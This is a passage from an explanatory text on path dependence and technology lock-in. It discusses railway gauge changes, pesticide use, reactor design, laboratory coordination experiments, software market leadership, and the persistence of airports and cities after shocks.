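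Spain and Russia exchanged little rail traffic with the rest of Europe until their networks had grown, and by then changing the gauge of their tracks was much more expensive. When Puffert wrote, the estimated cost for Spain was $5 billion. Spain had not converted, but during routine maintenance its railway was installing sleepers that could take either gauge, which would make a later change cheaper.

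Australia is the clearest example of how delay can raise the cost of changing gauge. In the early 1850s New South Wales persuaded Victoria and South Australia to adopt a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches. It then hired a new chief engineer and switched to Stephenson's gauge. Victoria, which had already ordered equipment, appealed to the British colonial administration, which declined to intervene on the principle of laissez-faire. In 1853, ending the mismatch would have cost £15,000 to £20,000. The estimate rose to £2.4 million by 1897 and £12.1 million by 1913 because the colonies kept laying track. Their separate government railways could not agree on how to share the cost. The national government began building standard-gauge routes between the state capitals only in 1957, and Victoria and South Australia converted their most important lines in the 1990s.

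In North America, private companies did much of the work of removing differences of gauge. Two American railways paid a large share of the cost of a third rail across southern Ontario, which lay between their networks. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased three lines across Ohio and narrowed their gauge. An owner with track on both sides of a break in gauge could collect the whole benefit of removing it, as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict. Puffert concludes that common ownership resolved more differences of gauge than any other arrangement.

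Cheap conversion helped American railways change gauge. Builders usually spiked the rails directly to wooden ties, so a crew could pull the spikes, push one rail inwards and spike it down again. The job was much harder on Britain's Great Western Railway, whose rails lay on long timbers buried in the ground. The Great Western had opened with a gauge of seven feet and did not finish converting until 1892.

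### Thirty-six hours in 1886

By 1880 the American South, with its five-foot track, was the largest region still cut off from the rest of the network. A few railways on its edges converted between 1881 and 1885 because they did more business with the North. That put competing southern routes at a disadvantage and created new breaks of gauge inside the region.

The fourteen major companies that remained were locked in. A company that converted alone would have lost its connections with its southern neighbours, but if they all converted together, they could keep those connections and gain new ones with the North. Their managers began informal talks in 1885, and at a conference in February 1886 they settled on 4 feet 9 inches, the gauge of the Pennsylvania Railroad. It was half an inch wider than Stephenson's gauge, close enough for the same trains to run on both.

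The South had used the five-foot gauge for roughly half a century when its railways stopped their trains early on Monday 31 May. Over the next 36 hours, according to the economist Gross, workers narrowed 13,000 miles of track by hand. They converted another 1,500 miles of branches and sidings within a few days, and workshops altered the locomotives and cars over several months before and after. Puffert cites an estimate of $150 a mile for track and equipment together, or about $2 million for the 13,000 miles.

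Gross adds that these railways were also running a cartel. In a summary published by the Cato Institute, he argues that the cartel may have helped them leave a bad standard by giving them somewhere to coordinate and by letting them recover their investment. The cartel kept its prices up after the change, so its members kept all the cost savings instead of passing any on to shippers. The railways' share prices suggest that investors expected large profits.

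The conversion shows that a large system can change almost overnight, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Few companies were involved, the work was simple, and the other gauge already worked on the rest of the continent. The southern companies still knew how to do everything the new system required, unlike the imaginary insurer whose claims staff had left.

### Farms that share their insects

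Farmers who want to stop spraying chemicals may need all their neighbors to agree. In *Sprayed to Death*, Cowan and Gunby (1996) used the theory of competing technologies to explain why chemicals remained the dominant way to control agricultural pests. The rival approach, *integrated pest management*, relies partly on insects that eat the pests.

In Puffert's summary of their argument, pesticide drifts over from neighbouring fields and kills the predators, so a farmer who stops spraying alone may give up the chemicals without getting the insects that were supposed to replace them. The predators also move between farms, so a farmer has more reason to rely on them if the neighbours do. Farmers also learn from local experience with whichever method is common in their district.

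Suppose a farmer has six neighbours. She earns 70 from spraying pesticide, whatever they do. With integrated pest management, she earns 100 if none of them sprays, and 15 less for each one who does. If all six spray, her income falls from 70 to 10 when she stops alone, though everyone in the district would earn 100 if they all stopped. If nobody sprays, her income falls from 100 to 70 when she starts. Either method can persist once established, so two districts with the same soil and crops may farm differently for years.

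Outside shocks sometimes break this pattern, as when pests evolve resistance to a chemical or a new pest arrives. If resistance cut the return on spraying from 70 to 5, the farmer in the example would stop even with six spraying neighbours. A new pest that no local insect eats could push a district towards spraying. Puffert reports that both kinds of event have upset local lock-ins to each of the two methods.

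Resistance may increase farmers' dependence on pesticides before ending it. As a chemical becomes less effective, farmers may spray more of it, which kills more of the pests' predators and leaves farmers needing still more chemicals. Agricultural researchers call this the "pesticide treadmill". Of these histories, it most closely resembles lock-in to dependence, because farmers who spray destroy what they would need in order to stop, as the Skolt herders did with their snowmobiles.

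The sceptics' usual remedy is a sponsor who subsidises the better technology, but this remedy is weak in pest control. Chemical companies sell pesticides and promote them heavily. *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* (2000) points out that integrated pest management is more of a public good and attracts much less sponsorship, so it needs support from society. A company could sell predatory insects or advice, but it could not easily charge neighbouring farmers who benefit when the insects spread to their land.

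Farmers have sometimes organised without such a sponsor. Choices' *Are Community-Based Approaches to Manage Herbicide Resistance Wisdom or Folly* describes joint campaigns against the pink bollworm in California and the boll weevil in the South. Both campaigns controlled their target pest and saved farmers money in the long run, but they took considerable time and investment. They are good evidence that farmers can act together, but not that farmers can give up chemicals, because each campaign aimed to eradicate a single pest.

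Other attempts have struggled. Florida's citrus growers face a serious disease called citrus greening. Singerman, Lence and Useche (2017) explain in *Uncertainty Undermines Area-Wide Pest Management for Citrus Greening in Florida* that treating a whole area is more efficient than treating one farm at a time. But a grower who doubts that the neighbours will take part has less reason to pay for a share of the work.

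Farmers can give up chemical pest control in one district and keep it in the next, so it has no single end date as the southern railway gauge did. The difficulty of giving it up does not prove that integrated pest management would be better everywhere. That depends on the crop, the local pests and how much weight one gives to harm beyond the farm.

### The submarine's reactor

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool its core and to slow the neutrons that keep the nuclear reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, or gas and graphite. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light water, and Cowan argued in 1990 that the early use of light-water reactors in submarines was a major reason for this.

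In Puffert's account of Cowan's argument, engineers adapted the light-water design from the reactors that powered American nuclear submarines. A report from NREL, a US government energy laboratory, also describes the commercial light-water reactor as largely an outgrowth of the Navy's programme. During the Cold War, the US government cared more about quickly showing the world that nuclear technology had peaceful uses than about finding the most efficient design for a power station. As engineers gained experience with light water, it became the rational choice for the next reactor, which gave them still more experience.

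Private buyers made these choices with substantial government support. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), federal policy directed the technology's development and gave utilities incentives to invest in it. The Atomic Energy Commission's research took about 20% of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s. Power reactors accounted for around 40% of the commission's research on average. The government also protected the industry against the cost of accidents. The department considers the value of this subsidy highly uncertain, but cites an estimate that by 2005 it was worth at least as much as the commission's total spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972.

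Light water's sponsor was a government pursuing military and diplomatic aims, so the case is weak evidence about how markets behave when left alone, the behavior Liebowitz and Margolis were defending. That government was also best placed to change course, since it could have paid for several designs to reach maturity before encouraging utilities to buy.

It is hard to know whether that would have produced a better reactor. Cowan argued that there were fundamental scientific and engineering reasons to think other designs might have proved better with as much development. The argument is reasonable, but it compares a reactor whose faults are known from decades of use with reactors whose faults engineers had less chance to discover.

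Railway history gives some reason for caution about expert judgments of which design is best. Many good engineers expected broad gauges to bring more power, speed and capacity. In 1872 the managers of Canada's Grand Trunk Railway, which had used a broad gauge for about twenty years, concluded that it had brought none of the expected technical advantages. Narrow gauges then came into fashion. The promoter of a line in Colorado believed that a three-foot gauge would cut construction costs by a third and make the trains cheaper to run. Americans built thousands of miles of such track before they stopped believing in the savings. In both cases, experts preferred a design for reasons that seemed sound, and only years of use showed that they were wrong.

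Light water's own record also needs to be read with caution, since much of its advantage may come from experience with building and running it. Canada built heavy-water reactors and Britain built gas-cooled ones, but comparisons between national programmes also reflect differences in regulation, management and the number of reactors built. On this evidence, the choice of light water was path dependent and may have been a mistake, but nobody has shown that it was. The choice has now lasted for more than sixty years.

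A better reactor design would still have trouble entering the market. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first light-water reactor cost 100, that each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of the next one by 10%, and that builders have completed 64. The latest costs 53. Suppose also that a rival design would be 20% cheaper at any given level of experience. Its first reactor would cost 80, and the cost would not fall to 53 until about the fifteenth. Real reactors have not always become cheaper with experience, but in this example the first utility to choose the better design would pay about 50% more than for a light-water reactor, and would have only the engineers' prediction that later ones would be cheaper.

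## Laboratory experiments on rival technologies

Nobody can rerun the 1950s with a different reactor to find out whether it would have been better. In a laboratory, experimenters can invent the rival technologies and pay volunteers according to what they and the others choose. The experimenters then know which option is inferior, decide how long a head start to give it, and can run the same market many times. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* quotes the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who gave these reasons for what they believed was the first laboratory study of the QWERTY problem.

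### Sixty markets

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tested David's argument that a worse product with a head start can win the market because everyone expects it to. Their products were *platforms*, where two kinds of people meet, such as buyers and sellers on an auction site. They put 80 volunteers into groups of four, with two people of each kind. Each market lasted 15 periods. Only one platform was open for the first five, usually the worse one. A rival then opened, and in each of the last ten periods all four people chose a platform at the same time. Everyone played in three markets, for a total of 60.

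A seller wants to be where the buyers are and the other seller is not, and a buyer wants the reverse. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, reprint the payoffs. In one version the better platform charged an access fee of 2 points per period and the worse one charged 5. After paying the fee, a seller earned:

| Who else is on the seller's platform | Better platform | Worse platform |
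|---|---|---|
| No buyers | 1 | 1 |
| One buyer | 7 | 5 |
| One buyer and the other seller | 4 | 2 |
| Both buyers | 10 | 8 |
| Both buyers and the other seller | 9 | 7 |

Each person earns 9 if all four use the better platform and 7 if all four use the worse one. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, since anyone who switched platforms alone would earn 1. In theory, a group that starts on the worse platform could stay there permanently.

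HKUST (2010), Hossain's university in Hong Kong, reported that every market in Hossain and Morgan's experiment tipped to a single platform, and it was never the inferior one. When the better platform arrived second and charged more, it took four periods to reach 90% of the market. When the better platform had the head start, some people switched to the worse newcomer for two periods and then returned. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of a QWERTY outcome lies "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace".

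This is strong evidence that a head start alone is not enough, but the better platform was also the safer choice, which made the subjects' decision easier. It gives at least as many points as the worse platform in every row of the table. A seller who had no idea what the others would do, and treated each one's choice as a coin toss, would expect 5.38 points from the better platform and 3.88 from the worse. Hossain and Morgan's later paper *When Do Markets Tip?* models people who reason only a few steps ahead, and predicts that the better platform will dominate if everybody uses only one. The table illustrates why, since people who expect the others to choose at random pick the better platform, and so do people who expect the others to reason like that.

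The groups also had a convenient moment to move. The rival opened to all four people at once, and all of them knew it.

### One payoff changed

Heggedal and Helland ran the original computer program with 48 students at a Norwegian business school and got almost the same result. They then gave another 60 students the same task but raised one payoff in the table above, so that a seller who had both buyers to himself on the worse platform earned 19 points instead of 8. Heggedal and Helland compare this to the high profits a firm can make when it has no competitor on its platform.

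Standard theory predicts that the change will make no difference. When both buyers are on the worse platform and the other seller is not, a seller already does best by joining the buyers, because that earns 8 points instead of 1 on the other platform. This situation also can't last, because the other seller is earning 1 point and could earn 7 by joining them, which would cut the first seller's earnings to 7 as well. The buyers are earning only 2 points each, so they have little reason to be satisfied.

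But with the higher payoff, the students stopped coordinating. These are the average shares of the better platform in the last market each student played, leaving out the periods of monopoly:

| Platform with the head start | Original payoffs | One payoff raised |
|---|---|---|
| Worse and dearer | 93% | 24% |
| Worse and cheaper | 98% | 33% |
| Better and cheaper | 99% | 51% |

All four people were on the better platform in 105 of 120 periods with the original payoffs, but in 9 of 150 with the raised payoff.

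One possible explanation was *risk dominance*. Roughly, an option risk-dominates another if it is the better bet for someone unsure what everyone else will do. If the other players choose by coin toss, the raised payoff increases the worse platform's expected value from 3.88 to 5.25, still slightly below the better platform's 5.38. In a second pair of payoff tables, the same kind of change did make the worse platform risk-dominant. Coordination failed about equally in both pairs, so risk dominance does not explain the failures.

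The students' choices fitted a simpler rule of repeating whatever has paid well. A seller who has once earned 19 points is likely to make the same choice again, while the people who earned 1 or 2 in the same period try something else. Heggedal and Helland call their change "seemingly innocent", and it makes no difference to an analysis of equilibria, but it offers students a prize worth more than twice what anyone earns when the whole group cooperates. Many real markets offer such prizes, so Hossain and Morgan's result may not extend to them.

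Heggedal and Helland point out in a footnote that these failures were not lock-in, because the groups never settled on the worse platform. Students were free to switch platforms and kept doing so, but they did not move together. With the raised payoff, they changed their choice from one period to the next 27% of the time, compared with 4% under the original payoffs.

The experiment also suggests that a head start matters more than Hossain and Morgan thought. Heggedal and Helland estimated that an initial monopoly for the worse platform reduced a student's chance of later choosing the better one by 9 percentage points under the original payoffs and 11 under the raised ones. They were less certain of the first figure, and each cell of the table is based on only four or five markets. Under the original payoffs, a few people stayed on the worse platform after the head start, but the groups still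 moved to the better one.

### Critical mass and the safer choice

In many technology choices, the better option is also the riskier one. Claudia Keser, Irina Suleymanova and Christian Wey (2012) studied such cases in *Technology Adoption in Markets with Network Effects*. They defined a technology's *critical mass* as the smallest share of users that makes it the best choice for everyone else.

Suppose ten people each choose between two technologies. The old one gives each user 8 points plus 1 for every person who chooses it, and the new one gives each user 2 points for every person who chooses it. Each person earns 20 points if all ten choose the new technology and 18 if all ten choose the old one. But a person does better with the new technology only if at least six of the other nine choose it, while the old one is the better choice if at least four others choose it. The only user of a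 technology gets 9 points if it is the old one and 2 if it is the new one.

Keser and her colleagues proved that in their game, the technology with the lower critical mass is also the risk-dominant one. In their experiment, people were drawn both to the technology that paid more if everyone chose it and to the safer one. Hossain and Morgan, working with Dylan Minor, found something similar in 2011. Heggedal and Helland report that when the worse platform was the safer bet, the better one's share stayed around 50% to 60%, while in the other conditions it quickly approached 100%. People also often fail to reach the best outcome in other laboratory games where it depends on trusting each other. Hossain and Morgan's perfect record in 2009 is therefore unusual, and they probably got it partly because the better platform was also safe.

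A new payment system needs enough shops and enough customers to use it. *Adoption of a New Payment Method* (2017), a Bank of Canada working paper that Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang (2023) developed into a journal article, models electronic money competing with cash. Electronic money costs both sides less per transaction, but sellers must pay a fixed fee to accept it. There is one equilibrium where everyone uses cash and another where everyone uses electronic money, and the group is better off with electronic money. In the experiment, people adopted electronic money very quickly when the fee was low. When the fee was high enough, sellers gradually learned to refuse electronic money, and most trade stayed in cash. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to lock-in to an inferior technology. The obstacle was that sellers had to pay the fee before they knew how many customers would use electronic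 money.

A product can reach critical mass more easily when some people value it more than others. *Enforced compatibility and control of switching costs in markets with network externalities* (Kopczewski, Krawczyk and Kusztelak, 2013) reviews a 2002 experiment in which groups with such differences coordinated better. Everyone could see that the keenest buyers would buy anyway, so joining them was less risky for the rest.

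Differences in taste can also keep two technologies in use, as in Arthur's model when returns stop rising, but they have to be large. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012) describes how Minor, Hossain and Morgan set up markets of four or eight people and expected half of the markets to stay divided between two platforms. Nearly all tipped to one platform, even when the two were identical. Both platforms survived only when each suited one kind of person so well that the fit outweighed the difference in quality.

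### Who goes first

Participants in these experiments knew what everyone else stood to gain. People often don't know this, and then each may wait for someone else to switch first. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled this problem in 1985, and Heggedal, Helland and Joslin tested their model in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2016).

Two people start on an old platform. Each receives a private random number between 0 and 10, which measures how much she likes the new platform. She can move immediately or wait to see what her partner does before deciding, but she cannot move back. If both stay, each earns 7. If both move, each earns her own number plus 2. If only one moves, she earns her number and the other earns 5.

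People with numbers below 3 should never move, because they get more by staying behind alone than by joining. Someone whose number is 6 gets 7.4 on average whether she moves first or waits. If she moves first, there is a 70% chance that her partner's number is above 3 and he follows, which gives her 8. Otherwise she gets 6. If she waits, there is a 40% chance that her partner's number is above 6 and he leads, so she follows and gets 8. Otherwise both stay and she gets 7. People with numbers above 6 should therefore lead, and those between 3 and 6 should wait and follow only if their partner leads.

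This rule leaves some pairs stuck. Two people who each have 5.5 would earn 7.5 apiece by moving together, but each waits for the other, so they earn only 7.

Subjects usually followed their partner's lead. Among those who should have waited, about 90% moved after their partner did, and more than 90% stayed if their partner stayed. They were less willing to move first. In a harsher version, where moving alone paid half as much, everyone with a number above 7.3 should still have moved first, but only 71% did. The figure was 92% in the original version, where people with equally high numbers gained by moving whatever their partner did. Subjects hesitated when the success of a move depended on their partner, so pairs got stuck more often than Farrell and Saloner's model predicts.

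Talking beforehand helped students move to the new platform. In a further session, 20 students could make non-binding announcements of their intended choices. When both people in a pair preferred the new platform, they nearly always said so and then moved. The southern American railways had a similar opportunity to share their intentions at their 1886 conference.

Heggedal and colleagues found that subsidies made the outcome less efficient overall, whether they insured people who switched first and weren't followed or paid pairs who both switched. One reason may be that some pairs are better off staying. If one person has 6.1 and the other 3.1, they earn a total of 13.2 by switching and 14 by staying, but a subsidy still encourages them to switch.

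### Costs and habits

Hossain and Morgan did not charge their subjects for switching platforms. Kopczewski and colleagues added a switching cost. They divided 180 students in Warsaw into groups of two sellers and seven buyers, who traded for 20 rounds. The product was worth 5 points to a buyer, plus 3 points for every user of a compatible product. Switching sellers cost nothing in some rounds and 5 points in others.

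When switching was expensive, sellers with many customers tended to make their products incompatible with their rival's. Buyers were more likely to get the cheaper product when switching was free or the rules required compatibility. But neither measure made sellers lower their prices, so buyers gained from switching more freely rather than from stronger competition.

Kopczewski and colleagues based their design on a 2009 experiment by Dang and Ackerman, in which a seller's earlier market share influenced buyers only if switching cost something. This suggests that in the laboratory, switching costs deter people from switching more than habit does, although 20 rounds are too few to form a very strong habit.

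Buyers will also pay more for a popular product. In Chakravarty (2003), *Experimental Evidence on Product Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, people bought in two stages. When one technology built a strong network in the first stage, more than 80% of later buyers chose it, even though it usually cost more. Their choice may have been reasonable, since a larger network can be worth a higher price. Sellers priced below cost in the first stage to build a network, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect a technology's sponsor to do.

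Switching is harder still when people don't know who should do it. Ballard and Boosey (2024), in *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, gave two people two platforms each and did not tell them which pairs were compatible. If they started on an incompatible pair, exactly one of them had to switch. If both switched, both paid the switching cost and were still incompatible. If each person has a 50% chance of switching, they have a 50% chance of becoming compatible in each round. If the cost lowers each person's chance of switching to 20%, their chance of becoming compatible falls to 32%.

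Ballard and Boosey found that people switched less as the cost of switching rose, at least when compatible platforms always worked. In another version, compatible platforms sometimes failed, so a failure could be due to either incompatibility or bad luck. Pairs then took longer to coordinate and did so less often. Some abandoned compatible platforms after a run of bad luck. They did this less with experience, and the gap in earnings between the two versions disappeared when switching was costly. Participants couldn't use the easiest remedy, which is to talk to each other.

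*Status quo bias* is the tendency to keep what one has because one has it. *The Qwerty Phenomenon* argues that earlier studies rejected David's idea because they left this bias out. The criticism fits some of the experiments. Heggedal, Helland and Joslin, for example, called their platforms "circle" and "square" so that nobody would see either as the default. This made the test of the model cleaner, but it removed a bias that may keep people on old technologies outside the laboratory. *The Qwerty Phenomenon* supports its case with examples of inferior products that lead their markets, so it has the same burden of proof as David. It also argues that such lock-in is temporary, because innovators eventually find a way around it.

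### From four people to a population

Small groups can escape an inferior platform by luck, but large ones need a leader, an agreement or a sponsor. Suppose a group of four will move to a better platform once three of them try it in the same period, and each tries it with a probability of 40%. Three or more will do so in about 18% of periods, so the group has an 86% chance of escaping within ten periods. In a town of 10,000 people with the same probability and the same three-quarters threshold, about 4,000 try the better platform each period, and the necessary 7,500 practically never do. Hossain and Morgan's four-person markets therefore probably make escape look easier than it is in larger markets.

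Their subjects also knew every payoff. Buyers of a new technology usually have to guess, and experiments in which the options' quality was uncertain have produced less reassuring results. In a web-based experiment by Drehmann and colleagues (2007), which Kopczewski and colleagues review, people in groups of 20 took turns choosing between two options. Each had a private hint about which was better and could see what earlier people had chosen. When subjects also earned more for choosing a popular option, the most common pattern, seen in 6 of 12 groups, was that everyone picked the option that had seemed more likely to be better at the start. They ignored their own hints and each other's choices, so they would never have found out if the initial guess had been wrong.

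People can also be less likely to follow a leader when they are unsure how good the new option is. Heggedal and colleagues contrast their own result with a 2014 experiment by Brindisi and colleagues. People in the 2014 experiment were unsure of the new option's quality, whereas those in Heggedal and colleagues' experiment were unsure how much their partner liked it. One person's move influenced the other's much less in the 2014 experiment.

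Mistakes cost little in these experiments too. In the Norwegian version, a student who left the worse platform alone for one period gave up 6 points, or 3.6 kroner, out of average earnings of 196 kroner. If the others followed, three periods on the better platform would make up the loss. A typist, by contrast, needs weeks to retrain. The Marginal Revolution post argues that the theory of lock-in should probably be abandoned except for languages, because switching languages is truly difficult. Occupational skills are also hard to switch, so they are more like languages than auction sites.

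Hossain and Morgan also did not let the unused platform deteriorate. It was as good when it opened in the sixth period as it would have been in the first, whereas people who stop doing a task may lose the skill to do it. Suppose the better platform's payoff had fallen by half a point for each period without users. After five periods, each member of a group that moved there would have earned 6.5 points instead of 9. Staying on the worse platform, which paid 7 points each, would then have been the right decision, and its advantage would have grown with every further period. An experimenter could easily add this rule, which would turn a test of lock-in to a version into a test of lock-in to dependence.

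## Statistical tests in markets, cities and patents

Laboratory markets are small, historians have mostly written about technologies that already looked like mistakes, and the statistical estimates for video recorders cover a single contest. Some economists have instead collected many markets and counted how often the better product won. Others have looked for an outside shock, such as a war, that pushed an industry or a city away from its old state, and checked whether it went back. It should return after the shock if conditions favour only one arrangement, but if several arrangements could last, a large shock may leave a different one in place permanently.

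Economists have often used shocks to measure *persistence*, which requires only a record of where people or businesses were before and after. They have rarely measured inferiority, which is harder because it depends on how well people would have done under an arrangement that does not exist and on what it would cost them to switch to it.

### Nineteen computer markets

In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) tried to measure quality. They studied 19 markets for personal computer products and services in the 1980s and 1990s, including word processors, web browsers and microprocessors, because network effects were thought to be strong there. Most of these markets had two or three competing brands.

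They measured quality using reviews in four computer magazines, which two trained raters converted into scores of up to ten. They measured a brand's network size by adding up its market share over the previous three years, since people replaced software about that often. They called a market efficient if the best brand, after allowing for price, had the largest share.

The average market leader lasted only 3.8 years. In several well-known cases, a newcomer got better reviews first and took the lead a few years later:

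| Newcomer | Leader it replaced | Better reviews from | Larger share from |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPerfect | WordStar | 1985 | 1989 |
| Quicken | Managing Your Money | 1988 | 1990 |
| Excel | Lotus | 1989 | 1993 |
| Word | WordPerfect | 1991 | 1993 |

Across all the markets, one brand overtook another in market share 34 times. In 30 of these cases, the brand that moved ahead was already the better one or became so that year. In another 18 cases, a brand took the lead in quality but no change in market share followed. Eight of these brands were already the larger, six cases involved small brands or brief advantages, and in the other four the data may have ended too soon. The six are ambiguous, because lock-in would also stop a small brand from winning after it improved.

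Network effects seem to have delayed the success of better products. The better product took the lead within three years in personal finance software, where people rarely exchange files, but took four or five years in spreadsheets and network operating systems.

Tellis and colleagues argue that network effects can also help a better product. If some buyers read reviews and the rest copy their colleagues, the copiers benefit from the readers' knowledge. Whether the better product wins depends on how many buyers read reviews. Suppose everyone starts with the worse product, and each new buyer either reads reviews and chooses the better one or asks three random users and copies the majority. If more than one buyer in nine reads reviews, the better product eventually takes the whole market. If only one in twenty does, its share stalls at about 6%.

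### What the reviews measured

The quality scores may partly reflect popularity. Tellis and colleagues described a product with the top score as "a market leader that offers exceptional performance", and one of the phrases that counted towards that score was a prediction that the product would establish a new standard. A reviewer who correctly guessed which product would become the standard could therefore produce a high score that predicted its success, even if the product was no better than its rivals. Tellis and colleagues found no sign that a large market share led to better reviews later, but their test used past market shares, so it could not detect reviewers who were anticipating future ones.

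In a commentary on the study, *Quality May Not Win*, Ratchford (2009) pointed out that the data include only products that companies had launched. A company that thought an established network was unbeatable might never have launched its better product. This is a serious gap, because Farrell and Klemperer conclude that entry is often too hard once a market has tipped to one of several incompatible products.

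Ratchford also noted that DOS and Windows had dominated operating systems for more than 25 years without being demonstrably better than the alternatives. The study treats PCs and Macs as separate markets, so it counts Windows overtaking DOS as a change of leader but leaves out the contest between Windows and the Mac. Windows could run DOS programs, so switching from DOS to Windows was much easier than switching to a rival system. Similarly, software that let one spreadsheet program read another's files helped Excel.

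Another commentator, Peter Rossi, questioned whether quality mattered more than network size. In the regression he trusted most, the coefficient on network size was nearly twice the coefficient on quality. Tellis and colleagues replied that the two variables were on different scales. When they standardised them, so that each coefficient showed the effect of a typical-sized change, the coefficient was 0.345 for quality and 0.197 for network size. This is a fair answer to Rossi's comparison, but the effect of network size is still more than half that of quality.

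John Morgan, who had helped run the platform experiments, and his co-author Jennifer Brown suggested that success could eventually lead to quality. A company that wins with a mediocre product can spend its profits on improving it, as they think Microsoft did with its web browser. Someone who compared the products years later would find that the best one led the market and might wrongly conclude that it had won on merit.

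Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, repeated the test on American video games from 1995 to 2007. They confirmed that quality and network size both mattered, but found that the strength of each effect changed over the life of a product generation.

Even with these doubts, the 19 markets are good evidence that having many users did not protect software companies for long when a better-reviewed rival appeared, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. But they provide little evidence about lock-in to dependence. Market shares always add up to 100%, so they cannot show whether an accounts department that had switched from Lotus to Excel could still have managed without a spreadsheet.

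### The airport that stayed in Frankfurt

In 1937 Berlin had the busiest airport in Europe and 30.8% of Germany's air passengers, while Frankfurt had 9.5%. After the Second World War, West Berlin was cut off inside East Germany, about 200 kilometres from the West German border. Frankfurt had overtaken Berlin by 1960. In 1988 Frankfurt had 36.5% of West Germany's passengers and Berlin had 8.4%.

In *History and Industry Location*, Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007) examined whether Germany's air hub returned from Frankfurt to Berlin after reunification in 1990. By 2002, when their data end, Berlin's share of passengers had fallen slightly and Frankfurt's had risen slightly. They estimated that reunification had almost no effect on the trend in either share.

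Their explanation is that the cost of building a hub can't be recovered by moving it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hub would earn 100 in Berlin and 95 in Frankfurt, and that building one costs 20. A hub that starts in Berlin stays there. If division cuts Berlin's earnings to 60, the hub would earn 35 more in Frankfurt, which is more than the cost of building there, so it moves. After reunification it could earn 100 in Berlin again, but the gain of 5 is less than the 20 needed to rebuild. At the original earnings, the hub therefore stays in whichever city it is already in.

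Frankfurt owed its position partly to luck. In the 1930s its airport was about as busy as those of Munich, Hamburg and Cologne. Redding and colleagues think it pulled ahead because the US military chose it in 1948 as the European terminal for its air transport service. Frankfurt then became the main airport for the Berlin airlift and gained a second runway.

Redding and colleagues tested whether Frankfurt had simply become the better site, and their evidence suggests it had not. In each of 15 other European countries, the largest airport of 1937 was still the largest in 2002, and it served the largest city. Berlin is Germany's largest city, so without division it would probably have kept the hub. Frankfurt was hardly closer to the world's other airports, and Berlin had more passengers from the surrounding 50 kilometres, 5.07 million against 4.55 million. About half of the passengers leaving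 Frankfurt were changing planes, and they were there because Frankfurt was already the hub.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if the hub moved, which comes closer to measuring whether Frankfurt is an inferior location. Passenger numbers would change little. At a profit of €10 a passenger and a discount rate of 3%, even an extra 2.5 million passengers a year would have a present value of only about €0.86 billion. The new terminal facilities then planned for Berlin would cost about €2 billion and were at best a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that leaving the hub in Frankfurt was not a remediable inefficiency. The study provides strong evidence of path dependence, but the resulting loss to Germany seems to have been very small.

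### Towns beside useless waterfalls

Early traders on North American rivers had to unload at rapids and waterfalls and carry their goods overland, a practice called *portage*. Richmond, Virginia, grew up at such a place. Inland tobacco growers sent their crop down the James River in small boats, and ocean-going ships could not sail upriver past the falls, so merchants gathered there. In the nineteenth century, canals and railways removed the need to stop.

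Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied what happened to portage towns, mainly those on the *fall line*, where rivers in the south-eastern United States drop onto the coastal plain. Philadelphia, Washington and Richmond all stand on this line. In 1880, the average fall-line county had 13.1% of the water-transport jobs along its river. By 1930 it had 2.6%. Yet the portage sites did not shrink relative to other places, including those that had once been equally densely populated.

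Bleakley and Lin compared the old portage sites with other places on the same rivers, which have similar land and the same water but never had falls. They found that population today is concentrated near the portage sites. It is denser where the river drains a larger area upstream, from which more settlers would once have sent goods. Augusta, Georgia, which had a large upstream area, is now about ten times the size of Louisville, Georgia, which had a small one.

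Buildings that earlier residents had paid for do not seem to explain why people stayed. Little of today's housing dates from when portage mattered, and it makes up a smaller share of housing at the portage sites than at the other places in the sample. Bleakley and Lin found no other single asset that explained why the towns lasted, although they could not rule one out. They favour coordination as the explanation. People and firms gain from being near one another, and they can expect others to locate where a town already exists.

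If this is right, the towns may be no worse off for their obsolete origins. Bleakley and Lin suggest that people might not care where a city is as long as everyone chooses the same place, much as Arthur's islanders did not care which side of the road they used. To show that Richmond was in the wrong place, someone would have to estimate how much better its people would live in a city of the same size elsewhere, which population figures do not measure.

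### Cities that came back

The recovery of Japanese cities after the Second World War is evidence against path dependence. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein studied 303 Japanese cities, many of which American bombers had devastated, mostly in the last five months of the war. If a city's future size depended mainly on its existing size, the worst-hit cities should have fallen behind permanently, because firms and workers would have preferred intact ones.

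Davis and Weinstein compared each city's growth from 1940 to 1947 with its growth afterwards. To separate the effect of bombing from other causes of wartime population change, they used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident. A coefficient of zero would mean that the losses were permanent, and −1 would mean that cities had fully recovered. The estimate for growth up to 1960 was −1.05. After controlling for prewar growth, they found that cities had recovered about three-quarters of their losses by 1960 and all of them by 1965. Government rebuilding money explained little of the recovery.

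Hiroshima and Nagasaki both returned to their earlier growth trends after the atomic bombings. Former residents might just have gone home, but the bomb in Hiroshima immediately killed at least a fifth of the population, and people could have settled in nearby cities of similar size instead.

Davis and Weinstein conclude that lasting features of a place, such as a coast, a river or a large plain, largely determine where people live. They also found that the regions most crowded in the year 725 tended to be the most crowded in 1998, although an early lead that kept reinforcing itself could produce the same pattern.

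Redding and colleagues point out that roads, some buildings and property rights also survived the bombing and could guide reconstruction. People who expected others to return to a ruined city had a reason to return too, so recovery could have come from the same kind of coordination that Bleakley and Lin describe. Given the deaths in Hiroshima, returning residents alone cannot explain the city's recovery, but coordination remains a possible explanation.

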